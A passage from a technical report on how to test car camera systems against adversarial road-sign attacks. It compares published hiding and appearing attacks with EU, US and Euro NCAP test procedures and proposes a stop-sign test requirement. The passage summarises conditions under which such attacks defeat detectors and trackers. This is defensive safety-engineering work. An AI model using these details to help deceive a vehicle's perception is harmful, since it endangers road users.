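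Tests with research vehicles have also used low speeds. *TwinIR* (2026) studied infrared lasers aimed at the cameras that a car uses to map the road around it. The test vehicle had six surround-view cameras and could drive itself, but the researchers kept it to 10 km/h or less on a closed field. Its onboard computer only recorded images, at 10 frames per second, so the attack could not influence the driving. At 10 km/h, the cameras recorded 3.6 frames per metre, five times as many as they would at 50 km/h.

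Tests on production cars include what these experiments leave out: the manufacturer's lens and exposure settings, its detector, its rules for storing signs and the actual movement of the vehicle. However, researchers cannot control the software or read its detection threshold, which an update may change between test days. Wang and colleagues reported the weakness in C2 to its manufacturer, so the results for that car may no longer apply to the version on the road.

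### Memory compared with a majority vote

Lu and colleagues argued in 2017 that repeated views protect a car, because a majority vote over recent frames would outweigh the few in which an attack works. Production cars with sign memory use a very different rule, in which one stored detection outweighs everything that follows. Applied to the earlier example of ten independent moments, the two rules give almost opposite results:

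| Attack | Success at each moment | Success against a majority vote | Success against memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | 90% | Over 99.9% | 35% |
| Appearing | 10% | Under 0.1% | 65% |

Memory protects against hiding attacks better than the vote that Lu and colleagues proposed, because the car will still display a sign after one good view, even if the detector misses it from most distances. This supports their broader claim that an attack limited to part of the approach is unlikely to hide a sign from a real car. The protection fails when an attack keeps working throughout the approach, as the two patterns that beat C2 did. Lu and colleagues had doubted that anyone could achieve this.

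In an appearing attack, each additional view gives the car another chance to detect a false sign and store it. A manufacturer could make this harder by requiring longer or more confident detections before the car stores a sign. But real signs would then be easier to hide, because a brief glimpse between two stretches of successful attack would no longer be enough for the car to store the sign.

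## How existing vehicle tests fix distance, angle and speed

Regulators and rating bodies already set test conditions for a car's approach to a sign or obstacle, but they assume nobody is attacking the car. The European Union requires intelligent speed assistance, which shows the driver the speed limit and either warns about speeding or limits the car's speed. The tests for it are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), described here as amended to September 2023.

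The US rule, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires cars to brake by themselves for vehicles and pedestrians ahead. The US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, adopted it in May 2024. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) corrected one of its pedestrian tests that November. Most new cars must comply from September 2029. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving that date to September 2031 (*Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*).

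Euro NCAP runs a voluntary safety rating for new cars. Its *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) covers speed limit displays and adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead.

| Test | Speed | Start of the approach | Position of the car | Amount of testing | Result required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, speed limit signs | Above the limit on the sign | At least 1.0 s of clear view | Centre of the lane | At least 3 different signs | Correct limit shown for every sign, at most 2.0 s after passing it |
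| EU, road drive | Not set | Not set | Not set | 400 km | Correct limit for 90% of the distance, and 80% on each type of road |
| US, stopped vehicle | Any from 10 to 80 km/h, or 70 to 100 km/h if the driver also brakes | 5.0 s before collision | Within 0.3 m of a straight path | No number of runs set | No contact |
| Euro NCAP, stopped car | 60 to 130 km/h in steps of 10 | 10 s before collision or 250 m, whichever is closer | Straight road and bend | Usually 3 of the 8 speeds | Full score for no contact, half for slowing by over 15 km/h |
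| Euro NCAP, road drive | Not set | Not set | Not set | At least 2,000 km | Correct limit for over 80% of the distance, plus a separate count of events |

### Start distances in seconds

Attack researchers usually start their drives at a fixed distance, such as 25 or 30 m. Official track tests mostly specify a time instead. In the European sign test, the view of the sign must be clear continuously for at least 1.0 second, during which a vehicle travels 14 m at 50 km/h and 36 m at 130 km/h.

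In the US test, the controlled part of the approach starts 5.0 seconds before the car would hit the vehicle ahead. The distance between them at that moment is

L₀ = 5.0 × (V − V_lead)

where V is the speed of the car under test and V_lead the speed of the vehicle ahead, both in metres per second. For a stopped vehicle, L₀ is 14 m at 10 km/h and 111 m at 80 km/h.

At 30 frames per second, a camera captures 150 frames in a five-second test at any steady speed. Over a fixed distance, it captures fewer frames the faster the car goes. Fixing the test's duration therefore separates the effect of speed from the effect of having fewer frames.

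Whether the car has room to stop depends on how long the time is. A start T seconds away is outside the minimum braking distance, v²/2a, if

vT > v²/2a, or v < 2aT

A car that brakes hard, at 6 m/s², when it is 5 seconds from a sign at its initial speed can stop in time from any speed below 216 km/h. If it starts braking one second away, it can stop only from speeds below 43 km/h. Both figures ignore the time the software needs to react. One second of clear view is acceptable in a test with a speed limit sign, since the car only has to display a number, but in a stop sign test most cars would see the sign too late to stop.

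Euro NCAP requires cruise control to be active 10 seconds before the collision or 250 m from the target, whichever is closer, so the 250 m limit applies above 90 km/h. At 250 m, a 0.75 m sign is 6 pixels wide in a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, so a sign test that started 250 m away would begin before most detectors could find the sign.

The US procedure allows any driving before the 5-second point, at any speed and in any direction. A test with signs would need stricter rules for this period, because a production car may have stored a sign from an earlier pass.

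The texts give few reasons for their numbers. The European sign test is meant to ensure that cars recognise temporary signs, such as those at roadworks, so the car must observe the test signs directly, without having their position in its map. That purpose doesn't explain why the view lasts one second or why the car has two more seconds to respond.

### Speed ranges and speed steps

Under the US standard, the tester may choose any speed in the range, and the driver must hold it to within 1.6 km/h. The requirement applies at every speed in the range, so a manufacturer cannot prepare for only a few known speeds. The same approach would suit attack tests, since an attack pattern can work at some speeds but not others.

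Euro NCAP sets test speeds in fixed steps and reduces the number of runs by asking the manufacturer for predictions. For each speed, the manufacturer predicts whether the car will avoid the target ("green"), slow by more than 15 km/h ("orange") or slow by 15 km/h or less ("grey"). The laboratory tests the highest green speed, the highest orange speed and one speed chosen at random.

Suppose a manufacturer predicts green results up to 100 km/h, orange at 110 and 120 km/h, and grey at 130 km/h. The laboratory tests 100 km/h, 120 km/h and perhaps 70 km/h. If the car hits the target at 100 km/h, the laboratory tests adjacent speeds until the results match the predictions. If the manufacturer provides no predictions, the laboratory tests all eight speeds.

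This procedure concentrates testing where performance changes, which the attack studies with only two speeds could not do. It works best if performance steadily worsens as speed rises, a reasonable assumption for braking that does not always hold for attacks. In the closed-loop simulations, ShapeShifter worked only at the lowest speed, while the redesigned attack on YOLO v5 worked best at the highest. A laboratory that tested only the highest speed at which a manufacturer claimed resistance could miss an attack like ShapeShifter unless the random selection happened to reveal it.

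In the European sign test, the car must drive faster than the limit on the sign, but the procedure doesn't specify a speed. The underlying requirement covers the car's full speed range, so three passes at similar speeds would check only a small part of that range.

The regulation is more specific about warnings. Cars that combine a visual warning with a sound or feedback through the accelerator must be driven past the sign in four speed bands, from 1–8% to 31–38% above the limit. For a 50 km/h sign, the lowest band is 50.5 to 54 km/h and the highest is 65.5 to 69 km/h. These bands scale with the limit, so the test uses speeds that drivers might reach on that road.

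### Position instead of angle

None of these tests sets a viewing angle in degrees. They fix the positions of the car and the object, which determine the angle. In the European test, the car drives in the centre of the lane past a sign positioned according to national standards, so the angle increases during the approach as it does on a real road.

The US tolerance on the car's path would also control the viewing angle well in a sign test. Before the collision warning, the car may stray at most 0.3 m sideways and turn at most 1 degree per second. For a sign 3 m to the side, a 0.3 m error changes the angle by about 1.6 degrees at 10 m and about a third of a degree at 50 m. Zimmer and colleagues attributed some of the fluctuation in their results to small differences in the car's path, and tests run within a similar tolerance would show whether they were right.

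The rest of the US layout would have to change, because it allows no overhead signs and no other stationary objects within 7.4 m of the car's intended path. A stop sign 3 m to the side would be too close.

Euro NCAP varies the target's lateral position by changing which part of the car's front would hit it. A stationary car is in line with the centre, and a motorcycle on a straight road is halfway between the centre and one side. Pedestrians and cyclists are at the edge. The laboratory must place them to within 10 cm.

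It also repeats the stationary-car test on a gentle bend with a radius of 787 m. On that bend, a sign facing straight along the road would be angled only about 2 degrees away from a car 50 m back, compared with 14 degrees on a bend with a radius of 100 m. The test mostly checks whether the car can identify the target's lane, and copying it would add very little to the range of angles in an attack test.

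### Signs, runs, kilometres and events

In the European sign test, the car must display the correct limit for every sign tested, but the regulation does not require it to drive past any sign more than once. With only three signs, a fairly unreliable system can pass. If a car has a 20% chance of misreading each sign, independently of the others, it has a 51% chance of reading all three correctly.

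The car has two seconds after passing the sign to show the correct limit, so the test measures whether it recognised the sign but not how early. At 100 km/h, it can do so up to 56 m after the sign. Below 20 km/h, the allowance is instead 10 m. The same criterion would be useless for a stop sign, which a car must recognise in time to stop.

In the US test, a car passes a run if it doesn't touch the vehicle ahead. The procedure for a stopped vehicle sets no number of repeats, and the requirement doesn't allow any runs to fail. Detection rates per frame don't affect the result, so a car can pass even if its detector misses the vehicle in many frames, or fail because a few misses lead to a collision. Scoring the whole approach is the most useful feature for an attack test to borrow, because the result includes the effects of the tracker, the memory and the brakes, and testers don't need to know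 how they work.

Partial scores, like Euro NCAP's half point for slowing by more than 15 km/h, preserve more information than pass/fail results. An attack that delays braking by 10 m and one that prevents braking altogether may both end in a collision, but at different speeds. Recording the vehicle's speed at the stop line would make the same distinction for attacks on stop signs.

The European road drive counts kilometres. Its result is

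share correct = distance with the correct limit / total distance with a known limit

The drive covers 400 km of public roads, at least 15% of it in darkness. Each of three road types makes up at least a quarter of the distance. Testers may stop after 300 km if the result has stayed within 5% during the last 50 km. A car can show the wrong speed limit for up to 40 km of the full drive and still pass, provided it is correct for at least 80% of the distance on each type of road.

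How much a misread sign counts depends on the distance over which its limit applies. It uses up half of the permitted error if the limit applies for 20 km, but 0.5% if it applies for 200 m. The car may also take the limit from its map during this drive, so a correct display does not show that the camera read the sign.

Euro NCAP moved its accuracy checks from the test track to public roads in 2026, according to *Euro NCAP* (2026), an article by the European Transport Safety Council. The drive covers at least 2,000 km in three to five countries, and accuracy is measured both by distance and by event. An event is usually a change in the actual speed limit or in the displayed one, and the two changes must occur within 2 seconds of each other. The protocol lists the event threshold as "80 -10%", which probably means 80% with an allowance of 10 percentage points.

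Counting events gives a sign the same weight whether its limit lasts 200 m or 20 km. It also captures false displays, because a change on the dashboard with no change in the actual limit counts as an error. Event counts are therefore better than distance counts for attack tests, and they could record hiding and appearing attacks separately.

The US standard also tests for false alarms, which is closer to what matters in an appearing attack. One test object is a 2.4 by 3.7 m steel plate of the kind used to cover holes during roadworks. When the car drives over it, automatic braking must not add 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more to the deceleration that manual braking would produce. A car would pass a test of this kind if a poster made its dashboard show a stop sign but never triggered the brakes. The United Nations regulation on emergency braking also covers false reactions, and GlobalAutoRegs'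 *UN R152* (2020) lists a 2021 supplement that revised how testers assess them.

### The stop sign item

Euro NCAP assesses one response to stop signs. If the driver does nothing, the car must show the sign and slow to 30 km/h or less. The function need not be on by default, and it earns 0.2 of the 40 points for vehicle assistance. During ordinary road driving, testers check that the car behaves as the manufacturer's documents describe. The protocol sets no approach speed, start distance or number of runs for this check.

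It assumes that roads with limits above 80 km/h have no stop signs. At the protocol's maximum cruise control deceleration of 5 m/s², slowing from 80 to 30 km/h takes

(22.2² − 8.3²) / (2 × 5) ≈ 42 m

A car that must slow to 30 km/h by the time it reaches the sign has to start braking at least 42 m away. All the newer attack drives started closer than that, so an attack test for this function would need a longer approach, even though the car does not have to stop.

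### Altered signs

The European regulation comes closest to mentioning attacks on signs, but it only excludes altered signs from the test. The sign must have no "significant damage (e.g. fading, reduced retro-reflectivity, bending, cracking, vandalism)" that materially affects its appearance, and nothing may cover any part of it, including foliage, snow, dirt or a deliberate covering during roadworks. The stickers from Eykholt's and Zhao's groups would almost certainly disqualify a sign on one of these grounds.

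The regulation allows "temporarily modified" signs in tests on public roads, to make sure that the car reads the sign instead of using a stored value for the road's usual limit. The modified signs must still be undamaged and uncovered, so they are ordinary signs with a different number.

The exclusions apply less clearly to attacks that use light. Zimmer and colleagues projected an infrared pattern that neither damaged nor covered the sign. The regulation requires recognition in all lighting conditions except direct blinding sunlight, which, read literally, could include a sign lit by an attacker's lamp. It also mentions day, night and headlamps, so the requirement was probably meant for ordinary lighting.

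The regulation also sets a general duty to minimise errors under real driving conditions, which could cover damaged signs, but it includes no test for them. Its only provision on tampering requires manufacturers to explain confidentially how they protect the speed assistance system from simple unauthorised changes, or to provide a second way to check that the system is working. This provision does not address stickers on signs, because they change nothing in the car.

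Euro NCAP's protocol has no test with deliberately altered signs, and the US standard covers vehicles and pedestrians, not signs. None of these three procedures gives a distance, angle, speed or attack success rate for an altered sign.

### Conditions that an attacker would choose

The official tests hold conditions steady so that different laboratories can get the same result. The US tests take place on a dry track, without rain or fog, and the car does not drive towards a low sun. The European drive follows a route that the manufacturer, the testing body and the approval authority agree on in advance. They must choose it so that the result depends on the car's technical performance, not on "an extreme route choice".

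That is fair for ordinary driving, where no one arranges the signs to cause errors. But an attacker chooses an extreme case, and can pick the sign, the pattern and the time of day. They cannot set the car's speed directly, but can choose a road where most drivers travel at the speed that suits the attack.

An average across conditions hides this choice. In the 2024 tests by Wang and colleagues, the production car C2 displayed the correct sign in 30 of 36 attacked runs, or 83%. It would have met an 80% threshold like those in the road drives, even though it failed every time against two of the printed patterns.

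Tests at randomly chosen conditions can also miss an attack. Suppose an attack works only within a 5 km/h band somewhere between 10 and 80 km/h. A single run at a random speed in that range has a 7% chance of falling in the band, and 14 such runs would miss it 35% of the time. Fifteen runs at regular 5 km/h steps would be certain to include it. Regular steps are therefore better at finding a weakness, but they make it easier for a manufacturer to prepare for particular test points than random speeds do.

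NHTSA reports that in preliminary tests, cars from the 2025 model year had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, even without an attack. An attack test this close to the limits of a car's ability would therefore also need runs without the attack, at the same speed and in the same light.

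## Setting the ranges of distance, angle and speed in a requirement

Attack researchers and engineers who write safety requirements choose their test views differently. The researchers mostly start from the camera and the sign. Chen and colleagues chose their 15 positions to mimic an approaching vehicle. Zhao and colleagues justified their distances by citing a braking distance of 20 m from 60 km/h, and their angles by arguing that a car may recognise roadside signs at up to 30 degrees. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), which introduced the FTE attack, divides the angles from −60 to 60 degrees into five regions, but one of them covers −30 to 30 degrees.

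Safety engineers base these ranges on what the car has to do. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives an example requirement in which the detector must identify pedestrians at a crossing when the car is 50 m away. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an emergency braking system, uses time instead of distance and requires the system to recognise a pedestrian once a collision is less than 4 seconds away. Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, recommend a detection range that depends on the driving scenario.

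A range that depends on the scenario is better, because neither a fixed 50 m nor a fixed 4 seconds works at every speed. With half a second of delay and gentle braking at 3.4 m/s², a vehicle can stop within 50 m from speeds up to about 60 km/h. It can stop within the distance it would cover in 4 seconds at its initial speed if that speed is no more than about 86 km/h.

Wang and colleagues derive two distance limits this way to decide which image sizes an attack should cover. The method below adds delay, angles, speeds and a minimum standard for the unattacked car. These additions and the figures calculated from them are new proposals.

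### The near limit

The near limit is the last point at which detecting the sign still lets the car stop in time. For speed v, delay t and deceleration a, it is

near limit = vt + v²/2a

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), braking takes 16 m at 6 m/s² and 28 m at 3.4 m/s². Half a second of delay adds 7 m, so the limit is 23 m with hard braking and 35 m with gentle braking. The half second is an assumption, which a manufacturer should replace with a measured value. A tracker that needs four frames at 20 frames per second uses 0.2 seconds of it, leaving 0.3 seconds for processing and for the brakes to respond.

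Other published assumptions give longer distances. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) also uses 50 km/h, but with a 1-second response and braking at 5 m/s². It allows for the car accelerating at 2 m/s² during the response, which brings the total stopping distance to about 40 m.

The gentle braking rate comes from research on human drivers. According to the National Academies, in field tests with more than 50 drivers, 90% braked harder than 3.4 m/s² and 90% reacted within 2.5 seconds. If the car only displays the sign and the driver has to brake, the reaction time rises from half a second to 2.5 seconds, and the distance limit for gentle braking rises to 63 m.

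The lower braking rate suits tests without an attack, where a car should be able to stop gently and so needs to detect the sign from at least 35 m away. The higher rate suits tests under attack, where stopping hard is still better than crossing the line, so a detection as late as 23 m is useful. A test plan has to add to both figures the distance from the camera to the front bumper, often about 2 m, and any gap between the stop line and the sign.

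The near limit applies to a car that has not started to brake. If a car stops detecting the sign while braking, it can fail to stop in time even when the loss begins closer than that limit. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, worked through a case of interrupted braking for a car approaching a stopped vehicle at 40 km/h. The car normally brakes at 2.01 m/s² and can brake at up to 2.86 m/s², so its minimum braking distance from 40 km/h is 21.6 m. The most dangerous interruption begins inside that distance, 19.65 m from the stopped vehicle. If the car accelerates for 0.48 seconds from that point, it can no longer stop in time.

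At 10 frames per second, that interruption lasts 5 frames. The tracker keeps the vehicle for 9 missed frames before dropping it, so Salay and colleagues conclude that the detector must miss at least 14 frames to cause a collision.

The same applies to a stop sign. A car braking gently from 50 km/h is still moving at about 30 km/h when it is 10 m from the line. Hard braking would stop it in 5.7 m, leaving a margin of 4.3 m. If the software lost the sign and released the brakes, the car would use up that margin in about half a second. A test should therefore continue until the car has stopped or crossed the line, even though an attack that first takes effect within 23 m cannot prevent the car from detecting the sign in time.

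Moving objects need a different calculation because they can enter the car's path. *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) describes methods that calculate every position a road user could reach within a set time and use those positions to determine which road users the detector must not miss.

### The far limit

The far limit of the distance range is the distance at which the system first reliably detects the clean sign as the vehicle approaches. Beyond it, a missed sign is weak evidence that the attack worked. In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, for example, the road test covered 0 to 30 m, although detection of clean signs dropped sharply at 25 m because of the camera's resolution.

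The far limit depends heavily on how "reliably" is defined. In tests by Wang and colleagues, YOLO v5 detected the clean sign in 98.7% of frames at 20 to 25 m, 89.4% at 25 to 30 m, 52.3% at 30 to 35 m and 25.3% at 35 to 40 m. They set the far limit at the distance where the detection rate for the clean sign is low, which here is 40 m. Requiring a detection rate of at least 50% would reduce the limit to 35 m, and requiring at least 90% would reduce it to 25 m.

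A low threshold makes sense for designing an attack, because even occasional detections can create a track, but a test result needs a higher one so that most misses are due to the attack. With a 90% detection rate, and if detections are independent between frames, a tracker that needs four consecutive detections has about an 85% chance of creating a track while the vehicle travels 5 m at 50 km/h and 20 frames per second. The proposal therefore uses 90%, and every nearer band must also reach it.

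But a strict threshold makes the test easier for poor detectors by shortening the range of distances it covers. At 50 km/h, the test would expose YOLO v5 to the attack only between 25 and 23 m, or about four frames at 30 frames per second. The requirement therefore also needs a minimum far limit. The car has to detect the clean sign by 35 m to stop gently, so with 5 m bands its detection rate should reach 90% from 40 m inwards. YOLO v5, using phone camera footage, would fail this requirement on the clean sign.

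Appearing attacks need different distance limits. A false stop sign can make the car brake at any point until the car passes it, so the range has no near limit. For the far limit, testers can use the greatest distance at which the system reliably detects a real sign of the same size as the poster.

### Angles from the road layout

On a straight road, the sign's offset from the camera's path determines the angle at each distance. For a camera in the middle of a 3.6 m lane, offsets of 2 to 6 m cover the usual roadside position and the smallest gap that FHWA allows in towns, which is 1 foot (0.3 m) from the kerb. The table gives the angles at the near limit for offsets of 2 m and 6 m.

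| Speed | Near limit, hard braking | Near limit, gentle braking | Angle at the hard-braking limit | Frames from 40 m to that limit, at 30 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 5 m | 7 m | 20–48° | 187 |
| 30 km/h | 10 m | 14 m | 11–31° | 108 |
| 40 km/h | 16 m | 24 m | 7–21° | 65 |
| 50 km/h | 23 m | 35 m | 5–15° | 37 |
| 60 km/h | 31 m | 49 m | 4–11° | 15 |

At 50 km/h, the viewing angle stays between 3 and 15 degrees at distances from 40 to 23 m. Testing 30, 45 and 60 degrees at those distances would add views that a car on this road never has.

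Wide angles matter at low speed because a slow car can still stop when it is almost beside the sign. But a sign 6 m to the side leaves the view of a camera that covers 25 degrees to each side about 13 m before the car reaches it. For those last 13 m, a test at 20 or 30 km/h has to use a wider camera, if the car has one, or rely on what the car detected earlier.

Three layouts need separate tests:

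- **Bends.** On a left-hand bend with a radius of 100 m, a sign 6 m to the right that squarely faces along the road appears at about 20 degrees all the way from 40 to 23 m.
- **Turns.** A car turning into a side road may first see the sign from 20 m or less and at a wide angle. Its far limit is the point where the sign comes into view.
- **Several lanes.** One extra lane between the car and the sign adds 3.6 m to the offset and raises the largest angle at 23 m to 23 degrees. The sign may also be larger. FHWA's *2009 Edition Chapter 2B. Regulatory Signs, Barricades, and Gates* (2009), since replaced, specified 36 inches (0.91 m) for stop signs on such roads.

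Height matters little for an ordinary stop sign. In towns, the bottom of the sign must be at least 7 feet (2.1 m) up. At that minimum height, the sign's centre is less than 3 degrees above the horizontal for a camera 23 m away and 1.4 m above the road. The angle is about 10 degrees for a sign at 5.5 m, the greater of the two heights in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, so signs above the road need a separate test.

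### Speeds from the roads where the sign stands

Wang and colleagues simulated speeds of 25 to 35 mph, which represent normal driving. A requirement for a 50 km/h road should also include much slower approaches, such as 20 km/h in traffic or after a turn.

The slowest approach gives the detector the most chances to find the sign. The camera captures 187 frames between 40 m and the near limit at 20 km/h, but only 37 at 50 km/h. A slow approach also helps attacks like ShapeShifter, which need time to make the tracker lose the sign.

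At 60 km/h, only 15 frames remain, and the gentle-braking limit is 49 m. A requirement that allows for drivers exceeding the speed limit by 10 km/h would therefore have to specify reliable detection from 50 m.

Speed can also affect how well an attack works. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) reports that its attack, which uses fluorescent material and ultraviolet lamps, became less successful as the car went faster. The paper attributes this to rapid changes in the sign's angle and to reflections from the material. But the angle at any given distance is the same at every speed, so motion blur could also contribute. If testers record the distance to the sign in every frame, they can compare the same views at different speeds.

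### Matching the attack to the range

If a requirement specifies only where the camera goes, a car can pass because the tester's attack was weak. Testing with a pattern optimised for a single view, like those of Lu and colleagues, understates the danger, and so does testing with one optimised for too many views, like Wang and colleagues' wide-range pattern. ShapeShifter failed at 60 degrees, but Chen and colleagues had not simulated the distortion at that angle, so the failure is weak evidence that a detector could resist an attack designed for it.

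The tester should therefore optimise the pattern for the same distances and angles as the test covers. Because the near limit depends on speed, each speed needs its own pattern. The range of distances is wide at low speeds, from 40 m down to 5 m at 20 km/h, so the tester should also try patterns optimised for parts of that range and keep the most successful one.

The requirement should also give the limits in pixels, because the detector's input is an image. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a 0.75 m sign is 38 pixels wide at 40 m and 65 pixels wide at 23 m. If the manufacturer switches to a camera with half the focal length, the sign is 19 to 33 pixels wide over the same distances. The old attack pattern was optimised for larger images of the sign, so tests with the new camera need a new attack and a new clean baseline.

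Wang and colleagues converted distances into pixels using nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings whose software can place an object in a street image at the correct size. They located the sign's four corners in the image and measured the distances between them. They also suggest marking the corners by hand.

The requirement has to specify where in the software these pixels are counted. If the software shrinks a frame from 1,920 to 640 pixels wide before detection, a 38-pixel sign reaches the detector with only 13 pixels.

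A requirement should still give the distance in metres for the drive, as well as the sign's size in pixels for the attack. With half the focal length, the sign spans 38 pixels at 20 m instead of 40 m. At 20 m, the viewing angle is about twice as large, and so is the motion blur at the same speed and exposure. The car may also be too close to stop.

### The requirement written out

For a hiding attack on a stop sign beside a road with a 50 km/h limit, the method gives this requirement:

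1. The object is a real stop sign, 0.75 m wide, on a post beside the stop line. It squarely faces the traffic.
2. Without an attack, the system must detect the sign in at least 90% of frames in every 5 m band from 40 m to the near limit. The car must stop before the line while braking no harder than 3.4 m/s². A car that cannot do this fails.
3. The laboratory drives straight approaches at 20, 30, 40 and 50 km/h, and at one more speed chosen at random from that range. At each speed, it places the sign 2, 4 and 6 m to the side of the camera's path.
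4. It adds an approach at 50 km/h on a left-hand bend with a radius of 100 m, and a turn at 20 km/h into a road where the sign stands 20 m beyond the junction. On the turn, item 2 applies from the point where the sign comes into view.
5. Each straight or curved approach starts 5 seconds or 50 m from the sign, whichever is farther. The turn starts before the sign comes into view. The driver holds the speed until the car brakes, and the run ends when the car has stopped or crossed the line.
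6. For each speed and layout, the tester optimises a pattern for the sign widths between the far and near limits. At 50 km/h and a focal length of 2,000 pixels, these are 38 to 65 pixels. The tester samples each width s in proportion to 1/s², at the viewing angles that occur at that width.
7. The tester also optimises a second pattern for the distances from the near limit to the line, to test whether the car can lose the sign while braking.
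8. Under attack, the car must still stop before the line, but it may brake at up to 6 m/s².
9. For clean and altered signs, the laboratory reports the detection rate in each band, the distance at which the car began to brake, and its speed at the line. If a production car does not reveal its detections, the laboratory records the distance at which the display changes, and judges item 2 by whether the car stops gently.

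The five speeds and three offsets make 15 combinations, and the bend and the turn bring the total to 17. Testing each of these with a clean sign and two patterns takes 51 drives before any repeats. The requirement still needs a limit on how many attacked approaches may fail.

Several items come from existing work. The two distance limits and the 1/s² sampling are from Wang and colleagues. The 5-second start is from the US braking standard. But at 20 km/h it would place the car only 28 m from the sign, inside the far limit, so item 5 adds a minimum distance. Euro NCAP's procedure includes a randomly chosen speed. The idea of attacking during braking is from *RACF*. In its trials, the attack started only after the vehicle had steadily detected the sign, and the researchers recorded how long the attack delayed braking. The 90% threshold, the different braking rates for clean and attacked runs,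 the offsets and the choice of separate layouts are new.

### Grids, random views, worst views and continuous drives

A fixed grid of camera positions, like the 15 used by Eykholt and colleagues, is easy to repeat and lets testers compare each altered sign with a clean sign photographed from the same position. However, it leaves the views between those positions untested. Testers could instead choose views at random or search for the view on which the system performs worst.

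Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) compared these approaches on image classifiers in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. They rotated digital images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width and height, without adding an adversarial pattern. The full grid had 775 combinations of rotation and shift. The gradient search started from a random combination and repeatedly changed it in the direction that increased the classifier's error. The table gives the share of images from two photograph collections that standard classifiers still labelled correctly.

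| Choice of view | CIFAR-10 (small images) | ImageNet (larger images) |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random view | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random views | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Worst view in the full grid | 2.8% | 31.4% |

A CIFAR-10 classifier looks fairly reliable on a random view but almost useless on the worst one. The gradient search did about as badly as a single random choice because it got stuck at combinations where the classifier did only slightly worse than at neighbouring ones. Ten random tries found about 80% of the failures that the grid found on CIFAR-10, and about 63% on ImageNet.

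A finer grid may expose few additional failures. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) also found that a grid search exposed the most failures, and that enlarging the grid to 7,500 combinations lowered accuracy only slightly further. But a system that passes at two neighbouring positions may still fail between them. Engstrom and colleagues found that the angles that fooled a classifier were often scattered among angles it classified correctly.

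These tests were easy to run on digital images, but nobody can drive 775 approaches for every pattern. In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) developed a more efficient search that learns whole regions of difficult viewpoints instead of single points. They used it to train classifiers on those viewpoints. For road signs, the search would have to stay within the distances and angles that the road allows, or it could return views that no car ever has.

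For a car with a tracker, the search should look for the worst approach rather than the single worst view, because one missed frame rarely matters. The worst approach could be defined, for example, as the combination of speed, offset and light that produces the longest run of missed detections before the near limit. A simulator can run this search cheaply. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) similarly looks for failures of an automated braking system in simulation by varying distance, direction, pedestrian characteristics and environmental conditions.

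Continuous drives cover distance best because the gaps between frames are far smaller than in any stationary grid, and the frames come in the order the tracker receives them. But 37 similar frames from one drive are much weaker evidence than 37 separate approaches, and the car follows only one path at one speed.

The requirement therefore uses continuous drives for distance and a regular grid for speed and offset, plus one random speed to make it harder to prepare for the test. A laboratory could add the few worst approaches found in a simulator search, but it would have to drive those too, because the pattern in *AdROD* worked from much farther away in simulation than when printed.

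## What attack success rate should count as failure

The requirement for a 50 km/h road doesn't specify how many attacked approaches may end with the car past the stop line. Earlier studies don't provide this number directly, because most report the share of frames in which a detector misses the sign. A car can meet a strict limit on missed frames and still fail to stop.

### Four scores for the same drive

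Testers could score an attack by its average success per frame, its success in the worst distance band, the longest run of consecutive errors, or the share of approaches that end in a wrong action. These measures can give very different results for the same attack, as an invented example shows.

A car drives towards an attacked stop sign at 36 km/h and records 20 frames per second, or one every 0.5 m. It needs about 13 m to react and brake hard, so the test counts the 40 frames between 33 and 13 m, ten in each 5 m band. As in Baidu Apollo, four detections in a row create a track and six misses in a row delete it. The car stops if it has a track at 13 m. The detector misses ten of the 40 frames, and only their order changes:

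| Frames missed | Average | Worst band | Longest run of misses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every fourth frame | 25% | 30% | 1 | No track forms, and the car crosses the line |
| The first ten | 25% | 100% | 10 | The car has a track from 26 m and stops |
| The last ten | 25% | 100% | 10 | The car loses its track at 15 m and crosses the line |

With a limit of 50% on the average, all three drives pass, although the car runs the stop sign in two of them. With a limit of 50% on the worst band, or of five misses in a row, the first drive passes although the car runs the stop sign, and the other two fail although the car stops in one of them. Misses are unlikely to be spaced as evenly as in the first drive, but a detector that detects a distant sign only intermittently can have the same effect.

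The average is still useful for comparison with earlier studies, and because it uses every frame, it can reveal a small change between two versions of the software. Its weakness as a pass mark is that it ignores where the errors occur.

Scoring by the worst distance band prevents good results at easy distances from hiding a weakness at others. But the score relies on fewer frames, and picking the worst of several bands overstates the attack's success rate. If an attack has an independent 20% chance of working in each frame, the worst of four ten-frame bands will show a success rate of about 33% on average.

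The longest run of misses is closer to what a tracker responds to, at least after it has established a track. Before then, the longest run of detections matters more, as the first drive shows. The number of frames in either run depends on the frame rate, so a limit should be in seconds or metres. Testers also need the detector's output, which production cars don't provide.

Counting wrong actions avoids these problems, but it takes more driving because each drive yields only one yes or no. It also gives the same score to a car that stops 10 cm before the line and one that stops 10 m before it. The share of approaches that end in a wrong action should therefore decide whether the car passes, while frame scores and stopping distances help explain the result and show where to test further.

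### The tracker behind a per-frame limit

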